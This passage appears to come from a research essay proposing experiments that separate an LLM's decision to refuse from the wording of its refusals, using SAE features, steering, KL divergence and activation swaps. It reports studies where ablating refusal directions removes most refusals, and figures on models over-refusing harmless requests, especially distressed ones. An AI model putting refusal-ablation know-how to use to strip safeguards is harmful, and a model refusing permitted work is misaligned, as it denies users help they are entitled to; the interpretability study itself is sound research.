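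The instruction might change the decision as well as the wording. Epifantsev and colleagues found that requiring a one-letter answer almost eliminated refusals. Researchers therefore need to compare refusal rates with and without the required sentence and rely mainly on combinations where the rates are similar.

Joad and colleagues came close to the fixed-wording condition by computing a refusal direction from prompts that forced the model either to agree or to reply "I cannot fulfill this request". Ablating this direction removed 19% of refusals in Gemma and 45% in a small Qwen model, while ablating a direction from ordinary safety prompts removed 76% and 84%. One explanation is that much of the ordinary direction relates to how the model words a refusal when it can choose the wording, which the forced replies left out. But the forced format may also have disturbed the decision, and in Gemma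 the effect of a direction depended heavily on how the team built it.

In another partial precedent, Zhao and colleagues asked their models whether requests were harmful, so the correct answer for a harmful request was "Certainly" instead of words of refusal. Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. On harmless requests, subtracting the refusal direction tended to change the correct "No" to "Certainly". The refusal direction therefore seems partly to control the choice between negative and affirmative words.

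### Refusal words without a refusal

The crossed design also needs replies that contain the words of a refusal but carry out the request. One example is a request to translate "Je suis désolé, je ne peux pas vous aider" into English. The correct answer, "I'm sorry, I can't help you", could match a refusal word for word.

| | Reply contains stock refusal words | Reply does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | "I'm sorry, I can't help you." | "Breaking into a house is a crime and could get someone hurt." |
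| Model carries out the request | Translation of an apology | Ordinary answer |

A feature for the decision to refuse should be active in the top row and inactive in the bottom row. A feature for stock refusal words should be active in the left column, whether or not the model refuses. The sentence for translation could include a legal warning or a statement about the dignity of an ethnic group, to test for domain-specific wording.

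The judge needs both the request and the reply, because a search for refusal phrases would count every translated apology as a refusal. Such a search is also less reliable than WildGuard on ordinary replies. In Joad and colleagues' check, it matched 90% of the labels that human raters agreed on, while WildGuard matched 96%.

### Two effects for each feature

Let P be the model's probabilities before an intervention on a feature and P′ its probabilities afterwards. The effect on the decision is

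decision effect = P′(*R* | *p*) − P(*R* | *p*)

The effect on wording compares the distribution of refusal texts before and after, counting only refusals. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over refusal texts *y* of P′(*y* | *R*, *p*) × log[P′(*y* | *R*, *p*) / P(*y* | *R*, *p*)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the new refusals become less likely under the old distribution. Suppose an intervention changes the reasons a model gives for refusing a burglary request as follows:

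| Reason in the refusal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 60% | 10% |
| Ethics | 30% | 30% |
| None | 10% | 60% |

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.1 log(0.1/0.6) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.3) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.90. The decision effect could still be zero.

Joad and colleagues' steering results allow a rough estimate of the divergence for a real model. Steering with the humanizing direction raised the share of Gemma's refusals that cited a lack of ability to 100%. The share without steering was perhaps 12%, judging by their experiment with rewritten prompts. The divergence would then be log(1/0.12), or about 2.1, with almost no change in the probability of refusing.

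Categories miss differences in phrasing, but researchers can also work with whole texts. They sample refusals after the intervention, compute each text's log-probability under both versions of the model, and average

[log P′(*y* | *p*) − log P(*y* | *p*)] − [log P′(*R* | *p*) − log P(*R* | *p*)]

The second bracket removes the change in the probability of refusing, so that only the wording remains.

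Researchers need to compute the divergence for each prompt before averaging. Suppose a model always refuses one prompt with a legal warning and another with a moral objection. An intervention lowers refusal of the first prompt to 20% and leaves the second at 100%. Legal warnings fall from half of all refusals to a sixth, and the pooled divergence is about 0.24, although the wording of refusals to each prompt has not changed. Small samples also produce divergences above zero by chance. Researchers can estimate this error by comparing two batches of refusals from the unmodified model.

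The answers deserve the same measurement as the refusals. The divergence over all replies splits exactly into three parts:

KL(all replies) = KL(refuse or answer) + P′(*R*) × KL(refusals) + [1 − P′(*R*)] × KL(answers)

The last part helps to separate the hypothesis from the simplest account, in which the topic alone determines the wording. A topic feature should change ordinary answers about burglary as well as refusals, while a feature for wording refusals should leave the answers alone. Four invented features show how to interpret the results, using the answerable versions of the prompts to measure the effect on answers:

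| Effect of weakening the feature | Change in refusing | KL for refusals | KL for answers | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | −0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | General decision or trigger |
| Feature B | −0.01 | 0.90 | 0.03 | Wording of refusals |
| Feature C | −0.01 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Topic |
| Feature D | −0.35 | 0.80 | 0.05 | Both deciding and wording |

### A generality index

Whether feature A belongs to a general decision or is a trigger for one domain depends on how evenly its effect is spread. Let *e*₁ to *e*ₙ be its decision effects in *n* domains, all of the same sign. A simple index is

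*G* = (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)² / [*n* × (*e*₁² + … + *e*ₙ²)]

It equals 1 when the effect is the same in every domain and 1/*n* when the feature affects only one. The numbers below are invented for illustration and give the size of the fall in refusal:

| Feature | Crime | Hate speech | Biology | Medicine | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Specific | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

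For the general feature, the sum is 1.16 and the sum of squares is 0.3374, so *G* = 1.3456/1.3496, which rounds to 1.00. For the specific feature, *G* = 0.4096/1.4424, or about 0.28. Multiplying *G* by *n* gives an effective number of domains, which is about 4 for the general feature and 1.1 for the specific one.

The index measures how even the effects are across domains, regardless of their size, so a feature with an effect of 0.001 in every domain also scores 1. It is unreliable when the effects have different signs, because an increase in one domain cancels a decrease in another. It can also be high when the effects really do differ. Joad and colleagues' ablation of a safety direction in Gemma removed far more of the content-policy refusals than of the ill-posed ones, yet *G* across the eleven sets is 0.95. Researchers should publish the separate effects beside the index.

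### Strengths below the ceiling

The same increase in the log-odds of refusing, log[P(*R*)/(1 − P(*R*))], can produce very different changes in the refusal rate. Suppose a feature raises the log-odds by 2 in each of two domains. If the model already refuses 50% of requests in one domain and 98% in the other, the rates rise to 88% and 99.7%. The effects are 0.38 and 0.02, so *G* is 0.55, close to the minimum of 0.5 for two domains. *G* would be 1 if it were calculated from the changes in log-odds. Experiments should use strengths that keep refusal rates well away from 0% and 100%, and should report effects in log-odds as well as percentages.

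In Llama, as in Gemma, steering weakly reveals differences between directions that are hidden when steering strongly. At the highest of Joad and colleagues' weak settings, the content-policy directions raised refusal of harmful requests from 44% to 56–60%, while the ill-posed directions raised it to only 46–55%. Over-refusal rose from 26% to 30–34% with either group, so the content-policy directions increased refusal of harmful requests more for a similar rise in over-refusal.

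### Scoring the first token and the whole reply

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, scored a model's initial tendency to refuse separately from its complete replies. To study whether emotional language makes models refuse harmless requests, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 512 requests, half of them harmful, each preceded by a sentence expressing either calm or distress.

For the first token, they chose equal numbers of typical refusal tokens and typical compliance tokens and computed

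*M* = log[P(refusal tokens) / P(compliance tokens)]

An increase of 0.7 in *M* roughly doubles the ratio. On harmless requests, distress raised *M* by 0.73 in Llama and by 3.23 in Qwen, where the ratio rose about 25-fold. The share of these requests refused in complete replies rose from 17% to 21% in Llama and from 6% to 23% in Qwen, so both scores rose on these requests.

They did not always move together when the team steered the models. The team steered along a refusal direction, and also along the part of it that lies within the span of 32 SAE features (the "feature subspace" below). The results for Qwen without the emotional sentences were:

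| Steering | Change in *M* | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.3% |
| Refusal direction, towards refusal | +0.41 | 8.9% |
| Random direction, positive | +0.26 | 8.9% |
| Refusal direction, away from refusal | −0.39 | 8.3% |
| Random direction, negative | −0.23 | 8.3% |
| Feature subspace, towards refusal | +1.10 | 11.7% |
| Feature subspace, away from refusal | −1.00 | 3.1% |

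Steering away from refusal along the single direction made a refusal opening less likely but did not reduce refusals. Anyone who checked only the first token would have concluded that the steering worked. The discrepancy may be partly procedural, because the team steered only at the end of the prompt when measuring *M* but throughout the reply when measuring refusals. It is also small, since two percentage points of the 128 harmless requests in the validation set amount to two or three requests.

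Miao and colleagues conclude that both the direction and the subspace affected refusal more than random controls did. In Qwen, this holds for the subspace but not for the single direction, which raised the refusal rate from 6.3% to 8.9%; a random direction changed it by exactly as much. Without the random control, this rise would have looked like evidence that the direction causes refusal.

They also matched the strength of an intervention to the natural effect of distress, by subtracting the average shift that distress caused in the selected features. This reduced refusals of distressed but harmless requests by 2.6 percentage points in Llama and 4.9 in Qwen. An amplified version had larger effects, which they report separately and do not treat as the result of undoing the natural shift. It would help if studies of domains also separated natural-strength interventions from amplified ones,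 and they could use the difference between matched prompts to set the scale.

The experiment does not completely separate the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal. In one example, Llama explained how to construct a fictional deception when the user sounded calm, but declined and suggested a mental health professional when the user sounded distressed. Distress therefore affected both whether Llama refused and what the refusal said. The amplified intervention also changed the tone of answers. In Llama, 9 of the 30 answers that had acknowledged the user's feelings became plain answers.

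### Readings before and during the reply

The position in the prompt where researchers read a feature matters less for predicting refusal than for interpreting the feature. Miao and colleagues trained probes to separate refused prompts from answered ones, using activations at the end of either the user's text or the whole prompt. In Llama, the AUC was 0.988 at the end of the user's text and 0.998 at the end of the prompt; in Qwen, it was 0.981 and 0.990. A probe can evidently predict refusal very well from the end of the user's text, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, activations mainly reflect harmfulness.

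Measuring feature activations during the reply adds information about wording, because expression features should be most active shortly before the words they promote. The required sentence makes these activations easier to compare, since every refusal then contains the same tokens in the same places. For example, if a feature's activation just before the word "help" differs between crime and hate speech, the next word cannot explain the difference.

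Researchers can also vary when they weaken a feature. If they weaken a crime feature only after the model has written "I can't help with that because", any change in the reason that follows is mostly a change in wording. Weakening the feature only while the model reads the prompt tests its influence on the decision, though this may also affect the wording. Comparing how each intervention changes the decision and the wording would show whether one feature triggers a refusal early and supplies its vocabulary later.

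### Transfer to a held-out domain

A probe trained on several domains may combine separate detectors without finding anything the domains share. For example, it could predict refusal whenever either a crime detector or a hate-speech detector is active. It would then do well on new prompts from those domains but fail on biology prompts. Researchers can check for this by leaving out each domain in turn, choosing the direction or features from the others, and testing them on the domain they left out.

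A transfer score puts the result on a scale from chance to the accuracy of a probe trained in the tested domain:

transfer = (accuracy after training elsewhere − 0.5) / (accuracy after training in the same domain − 0.5)

The matched quadruples allow transfer scores to be calculated between grounds for refusal. In Llama, the score is 0.78 from safety to knowledge refusals and 0.28 in the other direction. Transfer scores between domains would be more relevant to the hypothesis.

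The held-out domain should be clearly different from the rest. Leaving out burglary while keeping fraud would mostly test transfer within crime. The phrasing should also be new. In a similar test for emotion, Miao and colleagues reserved two of the eight sentence templates in each of six families for validation, but they did not hold out subject areas.

Even successful transfer would not establish a shared decision, because a general representation of harm would also transfer to a new domain. The probe should also be tested on harmful requests the model answers and harmless ones it refuses.

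### Swapping activations between matched prompts

Steering adds an amount that the researcher chooses, which may push the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Swapping copies a value from one prompt to another. Let *x*ₐ be the activation on a refused request about crime (the donor), *x*ᵦ the activation on an answerable request about hate speech (the recipient), and *r* a refusal direction of length 1. Replacing only the recipient's component along *r* gives

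*x*ᵦ′ = *x*ᵦ + [(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ)·*r*]*r*

If the donor's component is 8 and the recipient's is 1, the swap adds 7 along *r* and leaves everything perpendicular to *r* unchanged. If the model then refuses the recipient's prompt, the component from a crime refusal can produce a refusal in another domain. A refusal that mentions burglary or the law suggests that the component also contained something about crime, while one that mentions hate speech suggests that the wording came from the recipient's own prompt.

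The same method can be applied to features. Researchers can take two requests from different domains that the model refuses for the same reason, and swap the strengths of their domain-specific features. If the model still refuses both but each refusal takes on the other's wording, the features affect how refusals are worded. Repeating the swap on answerable prompts would show whether the features affect only refusals or any text about the topic.

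Copying a whole activation would be much less informative, because it would transfer topic, harmfulness and refusal together. But after a narrow swap, other positions and features still contain information from the original prompt, which may counteract the swap. As a control, researchers should swap activations between two refused prompts from the same domain and expect little change.

### A baseline for shared features

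A baseline for shared features comes from shuffling the labels "refused" and "answered" and repeating every step of the selection. A thousand shuffles show how much overlap to expect by chance. If the real lists of 1,000 features share 880 and the shuffled lists share 840 on average (both invented for this example), only a quarter of the possible excess is present:

(880 − 840) / (1,000 − 840) = 0.25

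The sets in Joad and colleagues' study share harmless prompts, but the ten that rely on WildGuard could each have their own group of 32, since its pool holds 430. Features that still appeared on every list would be better candidates for a shared core, provided they also reappeared in SAEs with other sizes and seeds.

### What each account predicts

The table gives the predictions of the four accounts. "Weakening" refers to a domain's own features, and *n* is the number of domains.

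| Test | General mechanism, wording from topic | Separate mechanisms | Shared decision, specific expression | Shared decision, specific triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening, with the same sentence required everywhere | Refusal rate stays the same | Refusal falls in that domain | Refusal rate stays the same | Refusal falls in that domain |
| Weakening, with free wording | Refusals and answers change in wording | Refusal falls and its wording may change | Only the wording of refusals changes | Refusal falls, with little change in wording |
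| Translating a sentence with a domain's refusal wording | Topic features active | No clear prediction | Expression features active, decision features silent | Decision features silent |
| Generality index of the strongest refusal features | Near 1 | Near 1/*n* | Near 1 | Near 1 for the decision, lower for triggers |
| Refusal direction tested in a held-out domain | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
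| Refusal component swapped into an answerable request from another domain | Refusal about the recipient's topic | No refusal | Refusal in the recipient domain's wording | Refusal about the recipient's topic |
| Domain features exchanged between two refused requests | Wording follows the features, also in answers | One or both refusals may fail | Wording follows the features, only in refusals | Refusals continue, with little change in wording |

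None of the experiments above seems to have crossed domain, ground and required wording, used translated apologies as a control, or measured the KL divergence of refusals separately from the refusal rate. They also seem to lack the generality index, tests of transfer to a held-out domain, swaps between matched prompts from different domains, and a shuffled baseline for feature overlap. The forced replies, the question about harm, the transfer between grounds and the separate scoring in *EmoRSS* each cover only part of one of these tests.
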